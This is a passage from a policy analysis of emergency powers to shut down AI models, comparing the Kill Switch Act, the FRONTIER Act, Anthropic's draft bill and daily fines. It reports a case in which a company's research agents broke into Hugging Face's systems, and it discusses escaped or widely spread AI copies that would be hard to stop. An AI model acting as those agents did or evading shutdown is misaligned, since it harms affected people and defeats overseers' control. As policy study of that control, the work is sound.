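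These pauses are good evidence that a developer can restrict a model and restore it in stages. They are weaker evidence about how an emergency order would work, because OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, and it was restricting research and internal work. The closest test of a public shutdown is still Anthropic's response to the June export order, though many customers could fall back on the company's other models.

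### Models beyond the reach of an order

Every restriction in the table works only if the developer controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues say their framework does not apply to open models because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

The Kill Switch Act might reach some copies of an open-weight model because it covers companies that operate a model, whether or not they developed it. A cloud company that sold access to someone else's open-weight model could receive an order if it had earned at least $500 million from that model in the previous year. The order would not affect a business running the same model privately on its own machines. FRONTIER's emergency power could cover an open-weight model trained with enough computing power, but an order to the developer would not recall existing copies.

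Restrictions before release would be more effective. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prevent the release of new models above its computing threshold while its pause lasted, The Standard reported. That would include open-weight releases. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, found no technical obstacle to limiting open releases. They were much less optimistic about making models that run only on particular chips, which would help if the weights got out. But a ban on open releases would take away tools like GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate July's attack.

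Stolen weights pose a similar problem, except that the developer never chose to give up control. An order to the developer would not affect the thief's copy. The Kill Switch Act does not clearly cover theft by a person. FRONTIER would make the developer report the theft, which could help investigators find the copy. If the thief was running it in a rented data centre, the operator could turn off the machines, but a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre would be much harder to stop.

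Copies on ordinary computers could be even harder to shut down. Barnett and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems confined to data centres, but they are not sure it would be technically possible to stop one that had spread widely across personal computers. They suggest further research on methods such as turning off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. For now, the largest models need far more memory than a home computer has, so the problem mainly concerns smaller models. A large model could perhaps run across many home computers at once, though Gruetzemacher expects it would be extremely slow. None of the bills gives officials a practical way to stop such a network.

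An order can more easily stop a developer's internal use of a model, because the developer still controls the machines. But the Kill Switch Act does not cover internal use, so Homeland Security could not have used the bill to make OpenAI suspend its long-running model. FRONTIER covers internal models above its computing threshold. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further and stop companies from training or modifying covered models during the pause.

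The Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold would exclude a firm that earned $400 million from a model last year, even if the model was as capable as one from OpenAI. The bill's other threshold, based on the cost of computing power, would cover fewer models as computing became cheaper, unless Homeland Security lowered the threshold. FRONTIER's emergency power and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act avoid both problems because they count the operations used in training.

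The Kill Switch Act also exempts organisations that use or share a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. If a university's research agents began attacking a power company, Homeland Security could not use the bill to order the university to turn them off.

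## Who checks the official who gives the order?

Under both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, the official who orders a shutdown also hears the first appeal against it. Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would make the government persuade a judge first. Waiting for a judge would leave a dangerous model running longer, but an official who can act alone could keep a harmless model offline for weeks.

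### A mistaken order under four procedures

Suppose the order to Northgate, the invented company in the hour-by-hour example, was a mistake. Investigators had misread the logs, and the agents breaking into servers were running on a rival's model. Northgate's engineers spot the error on the first day, but how soon they can restore the service depends on the law behind the order.

Northgate would have to obey a Kill Switch order at once, even while asking for it to be reconsidered. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives a company 48 hours to make that request to the Homeland Security Secretary. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused, even if no one has read it. Northgate would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill doesn't require a company to wait for the Secretary's answer before going to court, so Northgate's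 lawyers could try to get the order suspended on the first day, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

FRONTIER offers a fuller hearing but later review by a judge. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary must normally warn a company and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. The Secretary can skip the warning if the danger is too immediate, but must explain why in writing. Northgate would then have ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. The Secretary would have to show Northgate the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supported it, but could choose the hearing officer.

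The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaced it with a 90-day final order. Courts could not review the provisional order until a final one existed, except on some constitutional claims. If the Secretary let it lapse, Northgate could lose 45 days of business and never get an ordinary court hearing. The June export order kept Anthropic's models offline for 19 days, so an order of that length under FRONTIER could end before any judge reviewed it.

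Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to rule before a model was shut down. Commerce officials could not halt it on their own, even after deciding that it posed an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which summarises a Politico report. Northgate could keep running until the judge ruled, and might clear up the error before losing any customers.

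The same delay would also protect a model that really was dangerous. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates thought the draft would make such a model harder to stop, and that the company promised changes. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than FRONTIER, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

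On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom set up a panel to write an AI safety guide and asked it to consider a kill switch, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). One possible design would let state officials order a shutdown first and leave the company to ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which would suspend the shutdown until a judge could hold a fuller hearing. Under this design, Northgate would go offline immediately but might be back within days.

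| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | Act-first design for California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the model stops | As soon as practicable after the order | By the deadline in the order | After a judge agrees | When officials order it |
| Appeal to the official | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days | Application within ten days, decision within 30 more | None needed, because a judge decides | Undecided |
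| Earliest ruling by a judge | Any time after the order | After a final order, which may take 45 days | Before the model stops | Within days |
| When the order ends | No set date | After 45 days, then 90-day periods | Not reported | Undecided |

The Kill Switch Act looks harsher than FRONTIER, but Northgate could get a hearing before a judge more than a month sooner under it. The Act's main weakness is that its orders have no end date, so after 60 days Northgate could still be under the order without a clear right to challenge it.

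Customers have less protection than developers. Only the company that receives a Kill Switch order can appeal against it, so an ambulance service that relied on Northgate's model could not appeal. FRONTIER also gives only the developer a hearing, though it does not explicitly limit lawsuits over a final order to developers.

### Limits on the order itself

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Congress could settle much of this by writing limits into the law that grants the power, so that companies would have basic protection without having to win an appeal.

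Written findings commit an official to reasons that a court or Congress can test later. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary must publish the findings behind a final order, with any secrets removed, but need not publish the preliminary basis for a provisional order. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to explain the decision to Congress, but does not expressly require the Secretary to give the company reasons. Anthropic's draft would probably produce a written record, since Commerce would have to put its evidence before a judge. Commerce did not release the June order, so Just Security had to work out its probable legal basis from press reports.

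A "least restrictive means" rule would require the mildest measure that could remove the danger. Neither House bill contains one, and the press accounts of Anthropic's draft do not mention one. The Kill Switch Act requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident. FRONTIER lets the Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or ways of reaching the model, but also order a full shutdown without explaining why a milder measure would fail. An official may not know in the first hour which milder measure would work, so the rule would fit best when a provisional order becomes final.

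An expiry date prevents an official from keeping an order in force by doing nothing. FRONTIER has expiry dates, and the Kill Switch Act does not. But an expiry date achieves little if renewal is easy. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, each presidential emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 40 in force in 2022, including one that began with the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. FRONTIER is stricter because each renewal requires the Secretary to make a new finding based on current facts. However, the bill does not limit the number of renewals, and the same Secretary makes every finding.

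FRONTIER requires each order to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets them or the imminent risk has passed. The developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. The Kill Switch Act has no rule on lifting orders.

Aviation regulators rely on conditions more than on dates to decide when a grounding ends. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026), a study of how legal systems halt dangerous activities, describes the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the ban 20 months later, and each aircraft could fly only after its operator had completed specified corrections. Conditions also suit a dangerous model better than a fixed date, because 90 days may be too short to repair it, or much too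 long if the engineers finish in a week.

Both House bills require reports to Congress. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary must send certain committees a copy of each order within three days and report on the use of the power at least twice a year. The Kill Switch Act requires a report on each order but sets no deadline. Congress could use these reports to question the Secretary, but it could not cancel an order by a simple vote. Congress once gave itself the power to end national emergencies in a similar way, but the Cato Institute says a 1983 Supreme Court decision crippled that power. To cancel an order, Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto.

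Neither House bill offers compensation for a mistaken order. If Northgate earned $10 billion a year from its model, a 45-day shutdown would cost it about $1.2 billion in sales, and its customers would lose money too. The British amendment would have let the High Court order compensation in some cases. Paying for every mistake might make officials too cautious to act, because most emergencies look uncertain at first. Congress could limit payment to orders that a court later finds unlawful. That would still give the Secretary a reason to check the logs carefully.

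### When a hearing would come too late

A judge can sometimes rule within hours, but the attack on Hugging Face was over before anyone knew which company to name. Perez accepts that courts and agencies are least able to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act.

People also seem to stop harmful AI systems only rarely. Perez studied 1,213 incidents from a public database and found that nothing had stopped the system in about 80% of them. For economic, social and informational harms, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to order a stop. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly technical. A faster legal procedure would therefore do little about many rogue agents unless someone had also built a way to stop them.

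These figures are rough. Two language models from rival companies first sorted the cases, and they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of them. Perez then resolved the disagreements. The database also relies on public reports, so it probably omits incidents in which a company quietly switched off a faulty system before anyone noticed.

Perez also reviewed 40 laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system could restart. He argues that a stop button is only part of the answer, and that the law must also settle who may use it, what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts.

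Even a court order may not stop a model quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI fast enough. If the companies involved refused to help, the government would realistically have to go to court, and backup power might keep the machines running even after the grid supply was cut. On-site power kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

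Injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, may also cover less than the judge intended. Perez describes how Apple obeyed an order to allow links to outside payment pages, then charged a commission on purchases made through them. The court held Apple in contempt, but first it had to work out what the company was doing. A judge who ordered a developer to disable a dangerous capability would need technical help to notice if a similar capability remained.

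The same problem can help an official who loses in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court ruled that this did not breach the injunction, which covered only the first moratorium. A Homeland Security Secretary might also replace a blocked order with a similar one under the Kill Switch Act. FRONTIER makes this harder by forbidding a second provisional order against similar use of a model unless the facts are materially different.

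Older safety laws offer a compromise between acting alone and waiting for a judge. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Labor Secretary must ask a court to do it. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to 60 days, but only when going to court first would be impracticable. Congress could write a similar rule for AI and require a court hearing within, say, three days of any order made without one. The official could still act within the hour, and a company like Northgate would not wait six weeks to show a judge the logs.

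### The risk of political misuse

An official may use an emergency power to help an ally, punish a critic or win a concession. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that Homeland Security's new power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. Nobody has used the power yet, but critics of several political persuasions can point to the government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026.

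The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June export order turned a voluntary review of new models into de facto licensing, without clear authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press treats the earlier Pentagon ban as political, and compares officials' language about Anthropic with their attacks on law firms, universities and judges. The two courts that ruled on the dispute over the ban disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

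Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models. It wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". FRONTIER comes fairly close to that, at least once an order becomes final. The Secretary would have to state at the start the conditions for lifting the order, which would make it harder to add unrelated demands later.

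The threat of an order can also be enough to make a company comply, which leaves no order for a court to review. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, and according to Perez it did so under protest.

An official could also protect a favoured company by doing nothing. Neither House bill gives victims a way to appeal against a decision not to act. Congress could at least require the Secretary to give written reasons whenever he or she declines to act on a verifier's referral under FRONTIER.

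### What the Constitution might forbid

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. Courts allow exceptions in emergencies. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials close dangerous surface mines immediately, partly because the owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Officials had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days. The Kill Switch Act sets the same deadline but lets the Secretary refuse by staying silent, which may trouble a court. FRONTIER's hearing is more thorough, but a company might argue that a decision after 40 days is not prompt.

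Speech is a harder question because courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. A developer could argue that a shutdown silences it and deprives users of information. That argument would be weak against an order to stop agents from hacking computers, which is conduct rather than speech, but stronger against an order to stop a model from explaining how a virus spreads. FRONTIER partly avoids the problem because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available in a similar form elsewhere.

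A company could also claim that an official had issued an order to punish it for criticising the government. FRONTIER might make the company wait for a final order before a court could hear that claim. Its exception for constitutional cases covers challenges to the emergency section itself, or to the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, but may not cover a complaint that the Secretary misused a valid power against one company. Courts usually require very clear wording before they accept that Congress has barred them from hearing a constitutional claim, so a judge might well hear the case sooner.

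The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. If officials seized a data centre and ran it, the owner would have a strong claim. A claim over a temporary ban on running a model would be weaker because the company keeps its property. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Northgate would therefore probably get nothing for a 45-day shutdown unless Congress added a right to compensation.

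FRONTIER would also stop federal officials from using another law to avoid its safeguards. Its procedure would be the only federal way to restrict a model wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Courts could not read another statute as allowing such a restriction unless that statute expressly mentioned FRONTIER's emergency section. A developer could immediately ask the district court in Washington to block an order that broke this rule, so the order could come before a judge weeks sooner than one issued under FRONTIER. If the official cited some other ground, as Lutnick did in June, the developer would have to show that the risk of catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

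### What governors could do

FRONTIER's rule applies only to federal officials. The July text leaves states free to enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so a governor's disaster powers would probably remain in force.

A governor's emergency powers can be very broad. The Cato Institute points out that many state laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Once a governor declares a disaster, many of these laws let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. If AI agents took a state's hospitals offline, the governor could plausibly declare a disaster and take control of a local data centre running the model behind them. If the model ran in another state, the governor might be able to do little more than order hospitals to disconnect from it.

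Governors used their emergency powers heavily during the COVID-19 pandemic, and many legislatures then cut those powers back. In 2021, lawmakers in 45 states proposed more than 300 measures to limit what governors could do alone, according to Reason. More than 26 states had passed limits by November of that year, according to a RealClearPolicy article (2021) that praises the think tanks that campaigned for them. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that an emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Kentucky and Ohio also passed limits.

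The Cato Institute wants states to set rules for AI before a governor needs them. Under its proposal, an emergency declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would require new evidence and another vote. Legislatures would also list the tools a governor could use in an AI emergency and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property. The time limits would not slow the first response, but the limit on tools might, because commandeering a data centre could be the only way to stop a model whose operator refused to help.

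Cato's other proposal is to require an objective trigger, such as findings from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public fear or a laboratory's own warning would not be enough. Requiring an independent finding could prevent a governor from responding in the first hours of a crisis, because the finding might take days, as METR's did. Cato says that none of its reforms would have this effect. A state could avoid the delay by letting the governor act on preliminary evidence and requiring the independent finding before the legislature votes.

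## Would escalating fines make a developer obey?

An emergency order works only if the developer carries it out, because no federal official can switch off a company's model directly. The bills before Congress rely mainly on daily fines to make developers obey. For the largest developers, a day's profit from leaving a model on could be several times the highest fine in either House bill.

### The fines in law and in the bills

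| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum fine | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | Bill | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions | Neglecting the bill's duties, or defying an order |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, with a revision outlined in November | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaching an order; up to 10 years in prison if the breach is wilful | Breaking the reporting and verification rules, or defying an order |
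| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Law | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the Act's duties, or refusing a request to restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 53 | Law | $1 million per violation | Failures such as not reporting a serious incident |

Both House bills would fine a company the same amount for each day it disobeys. A daily fine that rises over time is still only an idea.

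The Kill Switch Act's higher fine also covers the duties that come with an order. In the U.S. House text, these include preserving the model's weights and telemetry, so a developer that stopped its model at once but deleted them could face the same maximum fine as one that kept it running. Homeland Security would impose the fine itself, after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard.

FRONTIER went to two committees of the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, and the planned revision may change its fines. The US Attorney General would have to sue to collect a fine for defying an emergency order. The Office of Rep. Trahan explains that state attorneys general could sue over the reporting and verification rules, but they could not sue over an emergency order. A company on good terms with the administration might therefore doubt that anyone would make it pay.

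The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would set a minimum fine instead. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a developer that deployed an advanced model without complying with a federal testing programme would pay at least $1 million a day. That rules out a token fine, although $1 million is less than 1% of the daily revenue of a company like Anthropic.

By contrast, existing export-control law, which Commerce used against Anthropic in June, sets a maximum fine for each violation. Legilist gives this as $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A bill it summarises would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the value. If Anthropic had ignored the June letter and Commerce had counted each foreign user as a separate violation, 10,000 users would have exposed the company to fines of $3 billion. A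 court might have rejected that way of counting, but few managers would want to take the risk. Wilful violations are also crimes.

### When disobedience would pay

A company that cares only about money obeys when the expected fine for one more day, plus its other expected losses, exceeds its gain from that day:

*p* × *F* + *L* > *G*

Here *F* is the daily fine and *p* is the probability that the company will have to pay it. *L* is everything else the company expects to lose by disobeying for a day, and *G* is the profit from keeping the model on.

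In May 2026, Anthropic said its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year, which is about $129 million a day. Suppose all of this revenue depends on the model named in the order, and half of it is left after paying the costs that would stop along with the model. Suppose also that the company is certain to pay the maximum fine and loses nothing else. Disobeying would then earn it about $64 million a day before the fine. After a $20 million fine, the company would still be $44 million better off for each day it disobeyed, and under FRONTIER's $10 million fine, it would be $54 million better off.

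The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Anthropic's other models stayed on in June, so an order against one model would probably put only part of the company's profit at risk. If that part were less than about 31%, the $20 million fine would exceed the gain from disobeying.

The margin is also a guess. A developer that has leased its chips for a year saves little by leaving them idle for a week, so its loss from stopping may be closer to its full revenue. But customers with monthly subscriptions have already paid, so a two-day interruption might cost the developer only some refunds.

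Finally, the company might not expect to pay in full. Homeland Security could choose any amount up to the maximum, and the company could hope to negotiate. If the company thought it had only a 50% chance of paying a $20 million fine, it would treat the fine as $10 million.

The formula is harder to apply to a model that earns no revenue, like the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. A company runs such a model to make progress towards its next product. If it believed it was a month ahead of its closest rival, it might value that progress at far more than $20 million a day, and officials could not check that figure against the company's accounts.

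### Fixed, revenue-based and growing fines

Fixed fines are simple, but they take the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies. A developer that just met the Kill Switch Act's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue from the model would earn about $1.4 million a day from it, so a $20 million fine would be nearly 15 times that daily amount. The same fine would be less than a sixth of Anthropic's daily revenue. Congress would also have to keep raising the fine as the industry grew.

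A daily fine set as a share of revenue grows with the company. It exceeds the profit from defying a shutdown order only if that share is larger than the company's profit margin multiplied by the share of revenue that depends on the model. If the margin is 50% and all revenue depends on the model, the fine would have to be more than half of each day's revenue, whatever the company's size. At the same margin, a 5% fine would be enough only if less than a tenth of revenue depended on the model.

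The EU caps its fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with turnover of $47 billion, that is about $1.4 billion, or roughly 22 days of the assumed gain. But the Commission's request to withdraw a model affects only sales in the EU, so the fine should be compared with the profit from those sales. If a quarter of the company's profit came from the EU, the fine would equal about 88 days of that profit.

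However, Article 101 bases the maximum fine on turnover from the previous financial year, and AI companies can grow very quickly. If a company now earning $47 billion a year had earned $10 billion last year, its maximum fine would be $300 million, which is less than five days of the assumed worldwide gain. A company that already expected to pay the maximum would not increase that fine by continuing to disobey.

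A growing fine avoids this problem. Suppose the fine starts at $20 million and doubles every day, with the other assumptions unchanged:

| Day | Fine for that day | Total fines | Total gain from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $20 million | $64 million |
| 2 | $40 million | $60 million | $129 million |
| 3 | $80 million | $140 million | $193 million |
| 4 | $160 million | $300 million | $258 million |

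The daily fine first exceeds the daily gain on day three, and total fines first exceed the total gain on day four. Day three matters more, because the company can stop disobeying whenever it likes. If it disobeyed for two days and then obeyed, it would keep about $69 million after paying the fines.

OpenAI's agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, so a company that responded only to this fine and waited two days to obey could have let most of such an attack happen. For obeying to be cheaper than disobeying from the first day, the fine would have to start above $64 million.

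American judges already use doubling fines against companies that defy court orders. In February 2023, a judge ruled that if Twitter missed a deadline to hand over records from Donald Trump's account, it would be fined $50,000, doubling every day. Twitter complied on the third day, when it owed $350,000, and an appeals court upheld the fine. That was a small sum for a company of Twitter's size, so the prospect of further doubling probably mattered more than the fine so far.

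A fine that doubled every day would need a limit. If it started at $20 million, it would total about $82 billion by day 12, far more than Anthropic's annual revenue in this example. A company could argue that the fine violated the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines, and a judge might reduce or cancel it. Managers who expected that would worry much less about the later doublings.

### A fine as a price

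If a fine is lower than the gain from disobeying, managers may treat it as the price of carrying on. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this idea at ten Israeli day-care centres in their 2000 paper *A Fine Is a Price*. Six of the centres began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty because they thought they were paying for extra care.

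A $20 million daily fine is very different from a nursery's fine of a few dollars, and executives who defied a federal order would be doing so in public. But the study suggests that if the fine is too low, a company that would have obeyed out of duty might instead weigh the fine against the cost of obeying.

When a model is believed to be dangerous, the government needs its developer to stop, and a fine that the developer can comfortably afford does not ensure that. The developer compares the fine with its own profit, while the danger falls mostly on other people. If a model were doing $1 billion of damage a day to strangers, its developer could still make more by paying $20 million than by stopping. There is still a case for letting companies pay to continue, because officials will sometimes be wrong. A developer with good evidence that its model is harmless could keep a hospital's service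 running at its own expense, and the fine would discourage developers who were only guessing.

### Prison, injunctions and customers

The calculation above set all other losses at zero, which makes disobedience look more attractive than it would be. The most important omission is probably prison. Under FRONTIER, anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A company can pay a fine out of its profits, but executives would have to serve their prison sentences themselves. The Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty.

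The government could also ask a court for an injunction. It would usually have to show that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. The U.S. House text of FRONTIER removes that requirement and obliges the court to act once the government shows that someone has violated an order or is about to. The Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security refer such cases to the Attorney General but does not relax the usual test. Under either bill, a company that ignored the injunction would be in contempt of court, and the judge could add fines like Twitter's.

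FRONTIER's fines also apply to anyone who knows about the order and helps the developer break it, which could include a cloud provider that kept running the model. The provider might earn only a few million dollars a day from that developer, so a $10 million fine could persuade it to turn off the machines even when the same fine would not persuade the developer. This may be the most practical part of FRONTIER's penalties, though a provider would need to know which machines were running the model. The Kill Switch Act's fines apply only to the company that receives the order.

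Losing customers can add to the cost of disobeying. In *United States*, a guide to the new rules, Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations. A bank might cancel a contract if its supplier openly defied a federal safety order, and other customers might leave because they no longer trusted the model. But a shutdown also drives customers away, so a developer that expected to lose more of them by stopping than by carrying on would have another reason to disobey.

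### Superfund's triple damages

The US Superfund law, passed in 1980 to clean up toxic waste, uses a penalty that depends on the cost of disobedience. The Environmental Protection Agency can order a company responsible for a polluted site to clean it up. A company that refuses without sufficient cause risks a daily fine. Congress first set the maximum at $5,000 and raised it to $25,000 in 1986, and inflation adjustments have since brought it above $70,000. For lesser offences, such as failing to report a toxic release, *42 U.S.C. § 9609* sets a separate penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

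If the company refuses, the agency can clean up the site, bill the company, and seek punitive damages of up to three times its costs. A company that refused a $50 million clean-up could owe the $50 million plus up to $150 million in damages. A year of daily fines at $70,000 would add about $26 million, so the damages are usually the greater threat.

A similar rule for AI would make the penalty grow with the harm. Suppose a developer ignored an order for two days while its agents did $300 million of damage to hospital computers. Triple damages could reach $900 million, compared with at most $40 million in fines under the Kill Switch Act. The developer would have a strong reason to stop quickly if it believed the official's warning.

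However, the Environmental Protection Agency can send in contractors to do the clean-up, whereas Homeland Security would still need the developer or a data-centre operator to stop the model. Superfund's damages are also based on the government's clean-up costs. For an AI law, Congress would have to include victims' losses, and a court would have to separate damage done before the order from damage done after it, which could take years for a fast cyberattack. A developer that thought its model was harmless would also expect to pay no damages, so the threat would have little effect when the company and the official disagreed about the danger.

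### Europe's daily penalties

The EU uses periodic penalty payments, daily charges that continue until a company obeys the Commission's order. Under EU competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, these can reach 5% of a company's average daily turnover. Article 101 of the AI Act does not include them, so a developer that refused to withdraw a model would face an ordinary fine under that Act. If the Commission could charge the developer in the earlier example 5% of its daily turnover, the developer would pay about $6.4 million a day, only a tenth of the assumed gain.

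Microsoft's dispute with the Commission shows how slowly such charges can work. In 2004, the Commission fined the company €497 million and ordered it to give competitors the technical information needed to make their software work with Windows. The Commission decided that Microsoft had not complied, and in 2006 charged it €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for about six months. The daily charge was less than 2% of Microsoft's revenue, which was about $120 million a day at the time. The Commission did not accept until October 2007 that Microsoft had fully complied. It later imposed a further €899 million, which a court reduced to €860 million.

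That case involved a long argument over what Microsoft had to disclose and how much it could charge. An order to stop a model is easier to understand and check. But the final penalty came years after the original order, and an emergency power cannot depend on managers fearing a penalty that far away.

Under EU competition law, once a company complies, the Commission can set the final payment below the total that has built up. This gives a company that already owes a large sum a reason to comply, but a company that expects the reduction may worry less about the daily charge from the start.

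### When the company thinks the order is wrong

A developer can obey an order while challenging it. Neither House bill would fine a developer for doing so, although the developer would lose sales while the challenge was pending. The fines matter when a developer keeps its model running because it believes the official has made a mistake.

Suppose Northgate, the invented company that received a mistaken order in the earlier example, disobeyed it for the five days the Homeland Security Secretary has to answer the company's request. Northgate could owe $100 million under the Kill Switch Act, or $620 million if the fine doubled each day. The bill does not say whether Northgate would still owe the money if a court later struck down the order.

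Fines can be so heavy that nobody dares to challenge an order. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a state could not enforce railway rates with penalties so severe that they frightened companies out of going to court. General Electric made a similar argument against Superfund cleanup orders, but the D.C. Circuit rejected it in 2010 because a company could refuse to clean up and wait for the EPA to sue. The company would owe no penalties if a judge found that it had sufficient cause to refuse, which can include a reasonable belief that the order was invalid.

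Neither House bill contains that defence. Under FRONTIER, a company can't contest the validity of a final order in a case about fines for breaking it, and would have to challenge the order in a separate case. It would usually have to wait for a final order before challenging a provisional one, so it might owe $10 million a day, or $450 million over 45 days, for disobeying an order that no judge had reviewed. Courts might well find this hard to accept after *Ex parte Young*, especially if the order turned out to be wrong.

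If Congress copied Superfund's defence in full, any developer could claim during the first hours of an emergency that it had a good reason to refuse, and its lawyers could argue about that reason for years. Congress could instead allow the fines to be cancelled only if a court found the order unlawful. A company with strong evidence could still risk refusing, but one merely hoping to win would have good reason to obey first.

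### Credit for cooperation

The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary, when setting a fine, to consider among other factors how serious the violation was, how much the company was to blame, whether it had broken the rules before, whether it tried in good faith to comply, and whether it voluntarily reported the violation. FRONTIER lists no such factors for its fines.

This credit would suit a company in OpenAI's position in July, when it tried to shut down every copy of its research model but missed a little-used one. Homeland Security could fine such a company very little and save the maximum for one that left its model running to protect its profits. The bill does not say how large the reduction should be, so a company could not be sure that admitting a violation would save it money. A fixed discount, such as halving the fine for a violation reported within a day, would make the reward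 clearer. The credit for good faith covers efforts to comply, so it might not help a company that openly refused because it thought the order was wrong, although the Secretary could consider any other factor that "justice may require".

The Act also forgives a trivial violation, or a "technical defect" that leads to one, if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period is sensible for a late form or a broken reporting tool, but a developer whose off switch failed during an emergency might call this a technical defect and claim 30 days to repair it while the model kept running. Homeland Security would surely dispute that reading, and Congress could prevent the argument by excluding emergency orders from the 30-day rule.

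## Could emergency prices ration the use of AI?

An emergency price would make a model expensive for customers to use and let each decide what to give up, whereas a fine penalizes a developer for disobeying an order. No AI law in force sets such a price, and no bill before Congress appears to propose one. The idea comes from electricity markets, especially the one in Texas, so the case for it rests on an analogy.

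### How a surcharge might work

Developers usually charge business customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Their billing systems already count tokens, so a government could add a surcharge to each one and raise it with the declared level of emergency. A customer might pay one and a half times the normal price at the first level and five times at the second. At the third, officials would order the developer to restrict the model instead of relying on price. Hospitals, emergency services and other listed critical users would pay the normal price at the first two levels.

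The list of exempt users would have to be short. If they accounted for 30% of all use and officials wanted to halve the total, everyone else would have to cut their use by about 71%.

The closest existing proposal is for a permanent tax with a different purpose. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, suggest a surcharge on inference at the point of sale, mainly because automation could shrink governments' tax revenue and lower living standards. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxes on data centres give companies a reason to move computation to another state or country, whereas a charge on a sale in Ohio applies wherever the chips are. But a sales charge misses a developer's internal use, because nothing is sold. To cover internal use, a government would have to charge for computing power itself, for example by the chip-hour, which would again give companies a reason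 to move.

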